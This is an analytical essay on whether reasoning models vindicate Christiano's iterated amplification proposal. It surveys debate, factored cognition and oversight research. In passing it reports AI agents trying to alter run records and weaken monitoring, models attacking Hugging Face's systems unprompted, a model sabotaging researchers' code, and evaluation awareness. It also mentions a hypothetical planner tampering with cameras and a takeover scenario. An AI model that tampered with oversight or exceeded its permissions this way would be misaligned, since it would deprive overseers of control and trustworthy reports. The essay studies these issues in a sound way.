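In ordinary supervised training, traits mostly stayed level or faded. With enough data, they persisted for at least 20 rounds without growing. When models wrote free-form documents for their successors, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth was also sensitive to small changes, as when a tendency to superstitious optimism grew with 24 starting examples but almost vanished by the sixth round with 26. When growth did occur in supervised training, the text often became incoherent, in one case turning into strings of lucky emojis.

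The results changed with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses by making one more likely and the other less likely. The preferred response came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original, so each round pushed the model further in the direction it had already moved. Traits reliably grew when each round continued from the previous model's parameters, but mostly did not when each round restarted from the original model.

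STaR restarts from the original model each round, while a long reinforcement learning run keeps updating the same parameters, as did the 2018 experiments with X. Reinforcement learning with a checker does not reward a response simply for being recent, so the growth need not carry over. It could if a trait tends to accompany success, as reward-seeking would.

Roe and colleagues see fading traits as good news because the traits they worry about are harmful. Christiano's induction depends on good traits surviving, so fading would be a failure there. Persistence is also ambiguous, since faults would persist as well as good traits. Christiano had hoped for something stronger, a corrigible model that would help repair its own flaws. None of the seven traits was corrigibility, and no model in the experiment had the opportunity to correct its successor.

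Models in use provide a little evidence about corrigibility. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken monitoring of internal work. These attempts clearly depart from what Christiano meant by corrigibility, since a corrigible agent would help people stay informed. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and the evaluation group METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with that reasoning.

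### Behaviour in unfamiliar situations

Christiano's largest technical doubt was about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and the most encouraging result on this comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas of their own. Giving advice is quite different from facing temptation, so the models must have learned something more general than a set of approved answers. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped.

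When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on cases resembling the test, its score on the test improved, but it did no better on separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have preferred this training, even though it generalised worse. The comparison agrees with Christiano's hope that a model could learn a broad disposition such as corrigibility from limited examples, though the models were older and one of the main tests was fictional.

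Pachocki is more doubtful about how robust such training is. He describes two current approaches. One rewards good behaviour during reinforcement learning, which works well on average but depends on training covering the right situations. The other draws on good behaviour already present in the model's training text, but it can fail under further training on very hard goals. The model's reasoning may then still sound respectable but be distorted to justify whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

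An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed the first weakness. Several of the company's models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. According to Pachocki, the agents followed the rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned in other settings. The incident is also some of the best evidence for written reasoning. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened.

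OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement could well be real, since monitors that watch actions had become better at catching Astra, and OpenAI changed both its pretraining data and its grading to achieve it. But fewer flags are harder to interpret when a model writes down less of its reasoning.

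Tests are also less informative when a model suspects it is being tested. 凤凰网科技 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test. A corrigible model would act the same way whatever it concluded. Showing that a model does this would require evidence from situations it believes are real, or from inside the network.

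## Did reasoning models descend from the safety proposal?

The published record traces the training of reasoning models mainly to expert iteration, a method from board games, and not to Christiano's proposal. Any resemblance between the two could instead come from a shared older source or from different people reaching the same idea separately. Most direct descendants of Christiano's proposal were methods for helping people judge AI systems. By the time OpenAI released o1 in 2024, few researchers were still working on iterated amplification itself.

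### Ought's experiments

Christiano's plan assumed that people can divide hard thinking into parts. Ought, a non-profit with Christiano on its board, called this the factored cognition hypothesis and tested it with people instead of models. Ought (2020) asked whether a group could judge an argument when each member saw only one step of it.

The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. One person read a review and made a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. They then argued for the claim with subclaims and quotations, even if it was false. A second reader added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review each looked at a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

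| What the argument contained | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The judges rarely accepted a false claim, but rejected most true ones. Even these results make the judges look better than they were, because Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data. Under three other settings, 67, 59 and 55 per cent of verdicts on the longest arguments were correct. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

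Some errors came directly from seeing so little. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, since one had finished college, but this was hard to show in a short quotation.

The work was also labour-intensive. A verdict on one of the longest arguments took an average of 32 judgements, on top of the work of the two people who had read the review. At that rate, 10,000 claims, each about a single page of text, would need more than 300,000 judgements.

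None of this is strong evidence against decomposition, because the arguments had at most two levels and the judges had little training. Ought hoped to reach five levels and to judge claims about whole collections of books. Wei Dai later commented on the announcement, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), asking whether it had been the last update and calling the results not very conclusive.

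Ought had by then turned to Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to search and summarise scientific papers. It presented Elicit as a continuation of the same work, since models could now do the small tasks that Ought had once given to people. To find out whether a study was double-blind, for example, Elicit could use a model to check whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo. EleutherAI, a research group, also tried decomposition with GPT-3, on arithmetic that the model could not do in one step. The experiments with people had been a substitute for capable models, so there was less reason to continue them once such models existed.

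### Obfuscated arguments

More serious evidence against the idea came from debate, a related proposal that Irving, Christiano and Amodei published in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and each turn narrows the dispute until it comes down to a single step small enough for a human judge to assess. Like iterated amplification, debate depends on people being able to trust a large argument by checking small parts of it.

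In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests in which people played the debaters and argued about physics problems. They found fixes for several ways of cheating, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but not for what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a fatal error without knowing where the error is. The honest debater can be sure that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to point to the mistake.

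They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is known not to be prime, though its factors are unknown. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it must be prime. At least one of these statements is false. To say which, the honest debater would have to know something about the factors, which are very hard to find.

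Spot checks rarely catch a single error in a long argument. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. Otherwise, the argument looks the same to the judge as a sound one. The judge cannot reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be just as long.

Barnes and Christiano also describe the problem in terms of computational complexity. If the debaters had unlimited computing power, a judge with modest resources could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They had extended this result to a larger class, NEXP. With realistic debaters, however, they could trust only conclusions in MA, a much smaller class where one side can give a complete proof short enough for the judge to check.

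Barnes and Christiano thought this might be an "important quantitative limitation for both IDA and Debate". In iterated amplification, one wrong subanswer among thousands could go unnoticed in the same way. People could still check some arguments too large to understand unaided, if the argument was small compared with the computation used in training, or if it still held despite several mistakes. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them. Theorists have since designed debate rules that avoid the problem under certain assumptions, but their work has not settled whether it will arise in practice.

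### Christiano's move to other questions

Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021. In *AMA*, an online question session that spring, he said that he mainly wanted to do more theoretical work, and that he would probably have left earlier if he had not ended up managing the alignment team after Geoffrey Irving left. He listed among his proudest achievements a line of theory that led to iterated amplification, then to a clear picture of its limits, and then to his next project.

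He described one of those limits on Filan's AI safety research podcast (Filan 2021). Splitting a question into parts won't reveal how tall the Eiffel Tower is, because somebody has to go and look. A neural network learns a huge number of such facts from its training data. People could in principle retrace that learning by studying all the data themselves. But the method requires each part of a task to be something the model can already do, and a model that can state the tower's height can't necessarily work out how to find it.

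Christiano suggested imitative generalization as a remedy. Alongside the usual training, this method would search for a kind of reference manual that people could use to do tasks they otherwise couldn't. H would then have the learned facts in a readable form. This supplements decomposition.

He next asked how to get a model to report the information it has. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that looks for actions with good-looking results. The planner might tamper with the cameras. The model would have information about the tampering, but people watching the predicted footage would see only happy humans. Breaking up the question does not obviously help if the model answers each part by predicting what a person would believe.

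Obfuscated arguments and learned facts are evidence that decomposition alone is not enough. Ought's results show more about the limits of small experiments with people than about decomposition. Christiano left partly because of what he had learned and partly because of the kind of work he wanted to do. Even then, he told Filan that he was still interested in training AI systems to help people answer harder and harder questions, and then using the answers to train better systems.

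### What continued with the safety aim

The closest successor appeared in September 2021. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. Few people have time to read a novel just to grade one summary, so the method divided the work:

1. A program cut the book into short sections.
2. People wrote summaries of some sections and compared summaries that the model had written. The model trained on both.
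3. The model summarised groups of its own summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book.
4. People judged these higher-level summaries against the shorter ones below them, without reading the book.

The model helped people supervise it on a task that would otherwise have taken them many hours, which was the purpose of amplification. People who had read the books rated about 5 per cent of the summaries 6 out of 7, roughly the average for a summary written by a person, and about 15 per cent 5 out of 7. Many of the others read more like lists of events than coherent summaries.

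The method differed from the 2018 algorithm in two ways. A fixed program split each book into parts, so no person decided how to approach a particular book. The finished model also worked through all the levels again for each new book, whereas distillation would have trained it to produce the final summary directly. One weakness of the method is that higher-level summaries can't recover a clue that a lower-level summary leaves out.

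A second line of work supervised the steps of a model's reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps of solutions to maths problems. They trained a reward model to predict whether each step was right, and scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A solution's score is the product of its step scores, so nine steps at 0.98 and a tenth at 0.2 give only 0.17. As in Ought's experiment, one bad step is enough to invalidate an argument. Choosing the highest-scoring of many attempts this way solved 78.2 per cent of a set of competition problems, compared with 72.4 per cent when a reward model trained only on final answers scored the attempts.

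A third line of work had models write critiques. William Saunders, who had worked on Ought's film-review experiment, led a 2022 study at OpenAI in which people found about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries when a model pointed out possible ones. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognise flaws they did not put into words. This gap is an early, practical version of the problem Christiano had moved on to. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic to find mistakes in code. A person working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, which supports the idea that a person and a model can judge better together.

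Work on debate also continued. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes an Anthropic project in which two AI systems argue before a human moderator, and calls the project a "fork of a longer-standing series of ideas" that includes the 2018 debate proposal. The project aims to ensure that whenever people rely on a model's answer, someone has fully understood why it is correct.

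Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, from August 2026, share the purpose of iterated amplification more than its method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI systems to work on ten alignment failures. The systems improved small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Christiano had likewise hoped that each generation of AI would help make the next one safe. But this project judged methods by their scores on public benchmarks, an external standard, which makes it more like expert iteration than a process that learns its standards from H.

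### Citations and people

*STaR* names expert iteration as an inspiration and describes its loop of apprentice and expert, but does not discuss iterated amplification. While developing R1, DeepSeek tried and abandoned a form of tree search that it credits to AlphaGo and AlphaZero. It also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, citing Lightman and colleagues, but gave that up because steps were hard to define and check, and the model could exploit the reward. R1 therefore drew little from the work on step supervision.

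The origins of OpenAI's o1 are harder to trace. The September 2024 announcement described large-scale reinforcement learning in general terms and gave no references, so the absence of Christiano's name means little. The team's background is more informative. Its main contributors included Lightman, Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju, who had worked on step supervision, and Noam Brown, who had built poker programs that search ahead during play. The team therefore had experience of both traditions.

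Jan Leike is the clearest link between the safety work and that team. He took over Christiano's team at OpenAI and co-wrote the papers on book summaries, step supervision and critiques. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who invented many of its reinforcement learning methods, also worked on step supervision. Barnes and Christiano thank him for helpful conversations. Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2018 paper with two others and now runs Anthropic, which trains its own reasoning models.

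These connections show that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about iterated amplification, but not that they used it to design reasoning models. Some evidence suggests they did not. Step supervision grades a model's reasoning, but OpenAI now tries to avoid grading the chain of thought during training, so if o1's designers started from step supervision, OpenAI has since moved away from it.

Christiano has a stronger claim to have influenced reasoning models through a different proposal, reinforcement learning from human feedback, from which they descend directly. He helped to develop it, and said in the *AMA* that making it more practical was one of the two things he was proudest of. That work showed that reinforcement learning could improve large language models, and companies still use it on reasoning models. The last stage of R1's training, for example, rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness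 as well as correct answers.

The loop seems to have been discovered independently more than once. Christiano set out his safety argument in March 2017, Anthony and colleagues published expert iteration in May, and AlphaGo Zero followed in October. In his essay for Forethought, Ord credits all three and describes the discoveries as independent. STaR then took the loop from expert iteration, so on the published evidence it resembles Christiano's proposal but does not derive from it.

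### Who noticed the likeness

Christiano was the first to point out the resemblance, when he compared AlphaGo Zero with his own plan, iterated amplification, in 2017. For language models, readers of an AI safety forum made the connection in 2022, two years before o1. They were discussing *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, by Huang, Gu and colleagues. In that paper, a model with 540 billion parameters answered each question many times with written reasoning, then trained on the reasoning that led to its most common answer. Its score on school maths problems rose from 74.4 to 82.1 per cent without an answer key.

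One reader suggested thinking of the language model as a simulated person. The method then amounts to asking simulated people to reason about a problem and training a new model on their conclusions, which is the basic idea of iterated amplification. The reader also invited sceptics to use such systems to look for problems, by showing either that ability stops growing or that amplified systems become misaligned. The method matched iterated amplification better than STaR did in one respect, because no external objective decided which answers were right. But Huang and colleagues relied on a majority vote, which gives H no role, and readers could find no sign that they had repeated the process.

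Another reader objected that the paper had only renamed an old technique, semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains partly on its own confident guesses. Others noted that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, had also learned from its own predictions, for about 350,000 sequences. If many methods train a model on its best outputs, a method's resemblance to iterated amplification is weak evidence that it descended from it. Some later methods could also share an origin in these older techniques.

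### How the name came to mean a capability method

In February 2025 Ord proposed the loop as a way to make language models much more capable. A developer could start with a model such as GPT-4o, let it reason at length as o1 does, and train a new model to give the same final answers without the hidden reasoning. Repeating this might improve a model greatly, as it had for AlphaGo Zero, which needed only 36 hours of training to surpass the version of AlphaGo that beat the world champion Lee Sedol. Ord thought this would arguably be a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities at an increasing rate.

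Ord kept Christiano's term "distillation" and mentioned that Christiano had developed the idea for AI safety. But the essay treats the loop as a possible danger. A company could use it to make an unreleased model far more capable without the public or regulators knowing. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires oversight only once a company deploys a model. Ord was also cautious about whether the loop would work, since it might level off quickly, need ever larger models or take years of engineering.

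Two months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues went further in *AI 2027*. In their scenario, AI researchers at a fictional company called OpenBrain make iterated distillation and amplification work on a large scale in March 2027. They amplify a model by letting it think for longer, use tools and consult other AIs, and by keeping the best attempts. They then use reinforcement learning to train the model to reach the same results in fewer steps. This produces Agent-3, a superhuman programmer. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, and the company's progress on algorithms becomes four times as fast.

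In this version, nobody uses iterated amplification to keep a model safe. OpenBrain's safety team starts trying to align Agent-3 a month after the breakthrough, and one of its methods is debate, which Christiano had worked on alongside amplification. The models also take over H's job, having become good enough at judging work that has no clear right answer. That assumption still looks optimistic for research proposals, because even the best model in Baig and colleagues' test judged them barely better than chance.

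*AI 2027* also links to the 2018 paper when it says that self-improvement for general intelligence had seen "minor successes". One critic objected that Christiano and colleagues had tested five narrow problems and had explicitly not shown that the method worked on wider tasks. A reader replied that the scenario cited the paper only as background, not as evidence for its forecast. The critic was right about what the experiments showed. The scenario also presents the work as a step toward self-improvement, whereas Christiano and colleagues were looking for a training signal for tasks that people cannot judge.

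The published explanation reuses Ord's diagram of the loop, so the line of descent is clear here, but it is less clear when the idea entered the scenario. Eli Lifland told Filan, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he wrote a first draft in early 2024, before o1 and Ord's essay, but that much of it later changed. Deep Cogito also adopted the name in 2025, for models it marketed for their ability.

The new meaning came from people worried about AI, not from companies trying to make their products sound safe. Ord was writing about how to govern AI, and the scenario's main ending has misaligned AI killing almost everyone. Thomas Larsen had done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Such people had come to believe the loop could make models dangerously capable, with or without the safeguards Christiano had wanted to build into it.

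## When does later use of an idea count as its vindication?

Reasoning models seem to have taken their training loop from expert iteration, not from Christiano's proposal. This leaves open whether they vindicate his idea. Scientists sometimes get credit for an idea that others reached by a different route, but a field can also keep someone's methods after abandoning the goal they were meant to serve. Philosophers and historians of science have suggested several ways to tell such cases apart.

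### Four tests

The philosopher Lakatos gave the most detailed test in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978). He judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a "hard core" of central claims and a "protective belt" of further assumptions. When a prediction fails, researchers keep the core and change the belt. For example, if a planet strays from its predicted path, an astronomer keeps Newton's laws and looks for an unseen planet that might be pulling on it.

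Anyone could protect a favourite idea in this way forever, so Lakatos required that changes to the belt lead to new predictions and that some of those predictions succeed. A programme is progressive if its changes meet this condition, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. A degenerating programme can recover if its unchanged core begins to yield successful new predictions.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), a prediction counts as new only if no rival programme makes it. Lakatos at first also required the predicted fact to be unknown. He later accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar that lets a known fact count if the programme's core was not devised to explain it. Without the amendment, Einstein would get no credit for explaining a slow shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had long known about.

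The American philosopher Larry Laudan separated methods from aims. According to Cíntora's *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims* (1999), Laudan thought that theories, methods and aims adjust to one another, typically at different times. He treated a method as a conditional instruction of the form "if you want A, do X". Evidence that X achieves A does not show that X achieves anything else, so a method that moves to a new aim needs new evidence, and its success there does not count towards the old aim. Martinez, in *Analysis of the Prevailing Views Regarding the Nature of Theory-Change*, objects that piecemeal change in the past does not guarantee piecemeal change in the future. But the test requires only that methods and aims can change separately, which a single clear case is enough to show.

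Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, describes revolutions as "non-cumulative" because a new framework can drop questions that the old one answered. Eighteenth-century chemists said that metals resemble one another because they all contain a substance called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry dropped phlogiston and for a long time offered no other explanation of the resemblance. Klein (2014) points out that Lavoisier also left ores and most plant and animal substances out of his system, although other chemists of the time were studying them. Kuhn's test is therefore to check which of the old problems anyone still works on.

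In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), Herbert Butterfield criticised historians who sort people of the past into friends and enemies of progress, as though everyone had been working for or against the present. This is more a warning than a test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change* notes that historians of science can record what changed and when, or can also ask toward what end it changed. Butterfield's warning applies when they ask about ends. Before calling an old idea an early version of a new one, a historian should find out what its author was trying to do.

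### Prout and the atomic weights

In 1815 the physician William Prout proposed that all atoms are built from hydrogen, so the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine seemed to refute this, since repeated measurements put its weight near 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and worked to improve purification methods. After careful measurements, the Belgian chemist Jean Stas concluded in 1860 that the hypothesis had no foundation. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some of the measured weights might be averages.

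Both sides had assumed that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school gave up that assumption. Most elements turned out to be mixtures of isotopes, atoms that differ in weight but behave alike in chemical reactions. About 76 per cent of chlorine atoms have a weight close to 35 and 24 per cent a weight close to 37, so the average is

0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37 ≈ 35.5

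The claim that atoms consist of common units with nearly equal weights survived, but the unit is not a hydrogen atom, because nuclei contain neutrons as well as protons. Atomic weights are also not exact multiples of hydrogen's. A helium atom weighs about 0.7 per cent less than four hydrogen atoms, since some mass is lost as energy when the nucleus forms.

Frederick Soddy, who helped to discover isotopes, called Prout's hypothesis the cornerstone of modern theories of the atom. Lakatos thought there had never been a rational reason to abandon the hypothesis, but said that the decisive step was "only a side-result" of work in a distant research programme. Chemists who believed Prout had never thought of separating elements in a powerful centrifuge.

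An idea can be vindicated by people who were not working on it, so Christiano's supporters can argue that reasoning models vindicate iterated amplification without showing that o1's designers had read him.

Lakatos's account also does what Butterfield warned against. Lakatos admits in a footnote that it is a "rational reconstruction", a tidied version of events, and that the real Prout denied there were any anomalies and claimed that chlorine's atomic weight was exactly 36. Prout's hypothesis came back in modified form, without his reasons for believing it.

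### Wegener and the moving continents

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, argued from 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. Coastlines on either side of the Atlantic fit together, and the same fossils and rock formations appear on both. Wegener thought tides and the Earth's rotation might push the continents through the ocean floor. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also believed Greenland was moving away from Europe by metres a year, when the true rate is a couple of centimetres.

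The evidence that persuaded most geologists came from the sea floor in the 1960s. Molten rock rises at mid-ocean ridges and records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools. The field reverses from time to time, so if new sea floor spreads outwards from a ridge, it should have magnetic stripes on one side that mirror those on the other. Surveys found that it did. No theory of fixed continents had predicted this. The continents turned out to move with the sea floor on large plates, so they do not have to plough through it.

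Historians generally say that Wegener was right about continental drift and wrong about its cause, but they disagree about why so many geologists rejected him. Naomi Oreskes has argued that American geologists did so less because he lacked a mechanism than because drift conflicted with their standards for doing geology. On either account, the core of the theory was that continents move, and the forces he proposed to explain the movement were part of the protective belt.

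### The alchemists' laboratory

Alchemists tried to turn cheaper metals into gold, among other things. Along the way they improved furnaces and glassware, developed distillation, and learned to make strong acids, including nitric acid, which dissolves silver but not gold. Chemists kept all of this, but in the early eighteenth century leading chemists publicly gave up trying to make gold.

The historians of science Lawrence Principe and William Newman have done much to restore the alchemists' reputation as experimenters, and have shown that people drew no firm line between alchemy and chemistry before about 1700. But neither takes the usefulness of distillation as evidence that the alchemists were right about gold. In Laudan's terms, chemists kept X and replaced A.

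Physicists later achieved the alchemists' aim of turning other elements into gold, using particle accelerators, though only in minute amounts and at enormous cost. This does not vindicate the alchemists, because nothing in their theories led to it and their methods could never have done it. Achieving an aim does not vindicate the people who held it if they were wrong about how to reach it.

### What is the core of iterated amplification?

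Lakatos's test cannot begin until somebody says which claims belong to the core. For iterated amplification there are two candidates.

On the capability reading, the core is that copies of a model working together can train a stronger model, and that the cycle can continue. The human overseer, H, belongs to the protective belt, so a developer can replace H with a unit test, as geologists replaced Wegener's tidal explanation of continental drift. Christiano's words give this reading some support. He called AlphaGo Zero a proof of concept, although no person judged its moves, and he acknowledged that a model might be amplified by thinking longer.

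On the oversight reading, the core idea is that human judgement can be extended to tasks beyond human reach without losing its intent. The loop of amplification and distillation is then part of the protective belt, which can be revised without giving up the core. The 2018 paper supports this reading because it emphasises the lack of an external objective, and so does Christiano's inductive argument, which was about safety throughout.

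Lakatos offers a way to choose between them. A claim belongs to the core because the people in the programme decide to protect it, so how they respond to trouble shows what they consider central. When decomposition ran into trouble, Christiano kept the problem of supervising systems that know more than people do and looked for other methods, rather than keeping the loop and looking for easier aims. This favours the oversight reading as an account of what he meant.

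Other people can still have a different programme with the same loop. Ord, *AI 2027* and Deep Cogito all used the name mainly for a way to raise ability. Lakatos also notes that a core develops slowly, through trial and error, and in 2018 Christiano was still describing a general outline.

### What each test would require

| Test | Capability reading | Oversight reading |
|---|---|---|
| Lakatos: new predictions from an intact core | Repeated gains that expert iteration does not predict, such as gains with no external objective | Good judgements on tasks that people cannot judge alone, with intent preserved over many rounds |
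| Laudan: separate evidence for methods and aims | Evidence that the loop raises ability | Evidence about intent, which gains in ability cannot supply |
| Kuhn: problems that dropped out | Tasks without a checker still improve | Somebody still works on judging tasks beyond human reach |
| Butterfield: what the author was trying to do | Ability was part of Christiano's purpose | Safety was his reason for proposing the scheme |

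Testing the capability reading requires an experiment that trains without an answer key. Two copies of a model could train on the same questions with the same amount of computation, one learning from its own majority vote and the other from answers that H assembles from subanswers. If the second kept improving after the first had stalled, and on questions more serious than the five toy problems of 2018, expert iteration could not explain the further gains. In 2022, Huang, Gu and colleagues trained only the first kind of model, apparently for a single round.

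For the oversight reading, an experiment might go like this:

1. Researchers choose questions that specialists can answer but H cannot, and keep the answers from both H and X, the model in training.
2. H works on the questions with copies of X. The researchers compare the results with those of H alone and X alone.
3. X trains on the joint answers, and the cycle repeats with harder questions.
4. After every round, the researchers give X chances to mislead H or to resist correction, in situations that X has no reason to think are tests.

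If Christiano's argument is right, accuracy will rise and misconduct will not. The specialists' answers serve only to grade the experiment, as the known solutions did in 2018, so they do not make it expert iteration. A good result on questions that some people can answer would not settle whether the method works on questions that nobody can. A bad result would be informative immediately, particularly if H and the copies did no better than X alone.

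Laudan also considered it irrational to pursue a goal that nobody could recognise on reaching it, which is a problem for the oversight reading. Preserved intent may be such a goal, because a model that has kept H's intentions can give the same answers as one that is hiding different intentions until it can act on them. If Laudan is right, developers acted reasonably when they dropped the aim of preserving intent but kept the loop.

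Cíntora argues that Laudan's requirement is too strict. A goal that nobody can fully attain may still be rational if people can get closer to it, and fallible signs of falling short may be enough to guide them. Preserved intent fits this description fairly well. No test can certify it, but Anthropic's researchers could tell it was missing when a model sabotaged their code.

By Kuhn's test, the losses are real but incomplete. RLVR left out the task of comparing transport plans, much as Lavoisier's system left out ores and resins. But other chemists went on studying those substances, and some AI researchers still work on tasks without answer keys, using rubrics, written principles and trained graders. The field has nearly abandoned the more specific problem of keeping a person in charge of each judgement as the model improves.

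### The objection from expert iteration

If expert iteration predicts everything that reasoning models have achieved, their success cannot favour Christiano's proposal over it. The argument can be made exact. Let L be the claim that the loop raises ability, S the claim that it preserves human intent, and E the success of reasoning models. Suppose that E is equally likely whether or not intent survives, as long as the loop works:

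P(E | L, S) = P(E | L, not S)

It follows that

P(S | L, E) = P(S | L)

so someone who already accepts that the loop works learns nothing about intent from E.

For example, suppose that before reasoning models someone gave L a probability of 40 per cent, and thought that if the loop worked it was as likely as not to preserve intent. The full proposal, L with S, then had a probability of 20 per cent, and so did L without S. Suppose also that E had a 90 per cent chance of happening if L was true and a 10 per cent chance if it was false. After E, the probability of the full proposal is

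0.20 × 0.90 / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.10) ≈ 0.43

This probability is more than double what it was. But the probability of L without S has risen by the same factor, to 43 per cent, so the odds between them have not changed. A supporter can truthfully say that events have made Christiano's whole proposal more likely, but the same events support a loop that ignores intent just as strongly.

Lakatos called a version of this difficulty the "tacking paradox". Anyone can attach an unrelated claim to a successful theory and seem to have made progress, so he required the parts to be connected by more than being asserted together. The parts of Christiano's plan are connected, because H was supposed to stay ahead of X with help from copies of X. If amplification did not work, the safety argument would fail too. The rise from 20 to 43 per cent reflects the removal of that way to fail. Even this increase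 is generous, because reasoning models rely heavily on a checker, and Christiano needed L to hold without one.

A supporter might look for successes that expert iteration gave no reason to expect. Christiano did not predict the most obvious one, readable reasoning that lets a weaker model catch a stronger one cheating, since he meant the finished X to answer without showing its steps. The 2018 paper correctly warned that powerful models would exploit proxies, but many safety researchers with other solutions in mind predicted the same problem, so the warning is not evidence for his solution in particular.

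Christiano's two-month lead over Anthony and colleagues does not help the case for vindication, because Lakatos compared programmes by what they predict, not by who came first. Zahar's amendment does not help either. It would let AlphaGo Zero count as support even though Christiano did not design his scheme to explain it, but only if no rival makes the same prediction.

Lakatos advised protecting a young programme from a strong rival if the programme would count as progressive without that rival. On the capability reading, iterated amplification qualifies, because reasoning models would look like a striking success for the loop if nobody had thought of expert iteration. On the oversight reading, the advice makes no difference, because even without expert iteration there would be no result about intent for iterated amplification to explain.

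### Vindicated, replaced or never tested

People who think Christiano was vindicated can compare him with Wegener, who gets credit for continental drift even though he was wrong about the forces that cause it. Christiano argued in 2017 that a model could keep learning from a more capable version of itself, and companies now build products this way, though a checker often replaces the human in his proposal. Some of the original purpose has returned as well. People write the principles that models learn from, models help people find mistakes, and overseers can read at least part of how a model reached its answer.

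The comparison works for the capability reading but is weaker for the oversight reading. Whether a continent has moved doesn't depend on what pushed it, but the goals a model learns depend partly on where its training signal comes from. Christiano expected intent to be preserved because a trustworthy person with trustworthy helpers would make the judgements. If unit tests replace that person, this reason no longer applies, and a supporter would need another, such as Kutasov and colleagues' evidence that models can generalise well from training on principles.

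The argument for replacement is that developers treated iterated amplification as chemists treated alchemy, keeping a useful procedure but changing its purpose. They also had what Lakatos considered an objective reason to drop a research programme, a rival that explains its successes and goes further. Here the rival is expert iteration, which explains why training with a checker works and why training on a vote can entrench mistakes.

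Critics can add a complaint that Lakatos made about the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap set out to show how facts support scientific theories and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos called a change of problem degenerating when the new problems matter less than the original one. Iterated amplification was meant for economic policy and the defence of computer networks, but the loop that succeeded was first shown to work on school mathematics contests.

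That complaint is unfair to the developers, most of whom never adopted Christiano's problem and so did not abandon it. The new problems have also turned out to matter a great deal. The comparison with alchemy doesn't fit the aim of extending human judgement. Chemists gave up trying to make gold because they came to believe that they couldn't. The obfuscated arguments problem is evidence against one way of extending human judgement, but nobody has shown that extending it is impossible, and companies have a greater need for it as their models improve.

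The third view is that nobody has tested the safety claim, which leaves it in the same position as Prout's claim about atoms before 1910. Stas weighed chlorine more and more precisely, but he was weighing a mixture, so his results could not settle whether Prout was right. Soddy compared such work to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty. Benchmark scores may be similar, because they measure how well a model does after training with a checker, while Christiano's claim was about what happens to intent when people supply the judgements. Studies of safety in current models come closer, but they too mostly examine other training signals. Roe and colleagues followed traits over many rounds, but did not include corrigibility.

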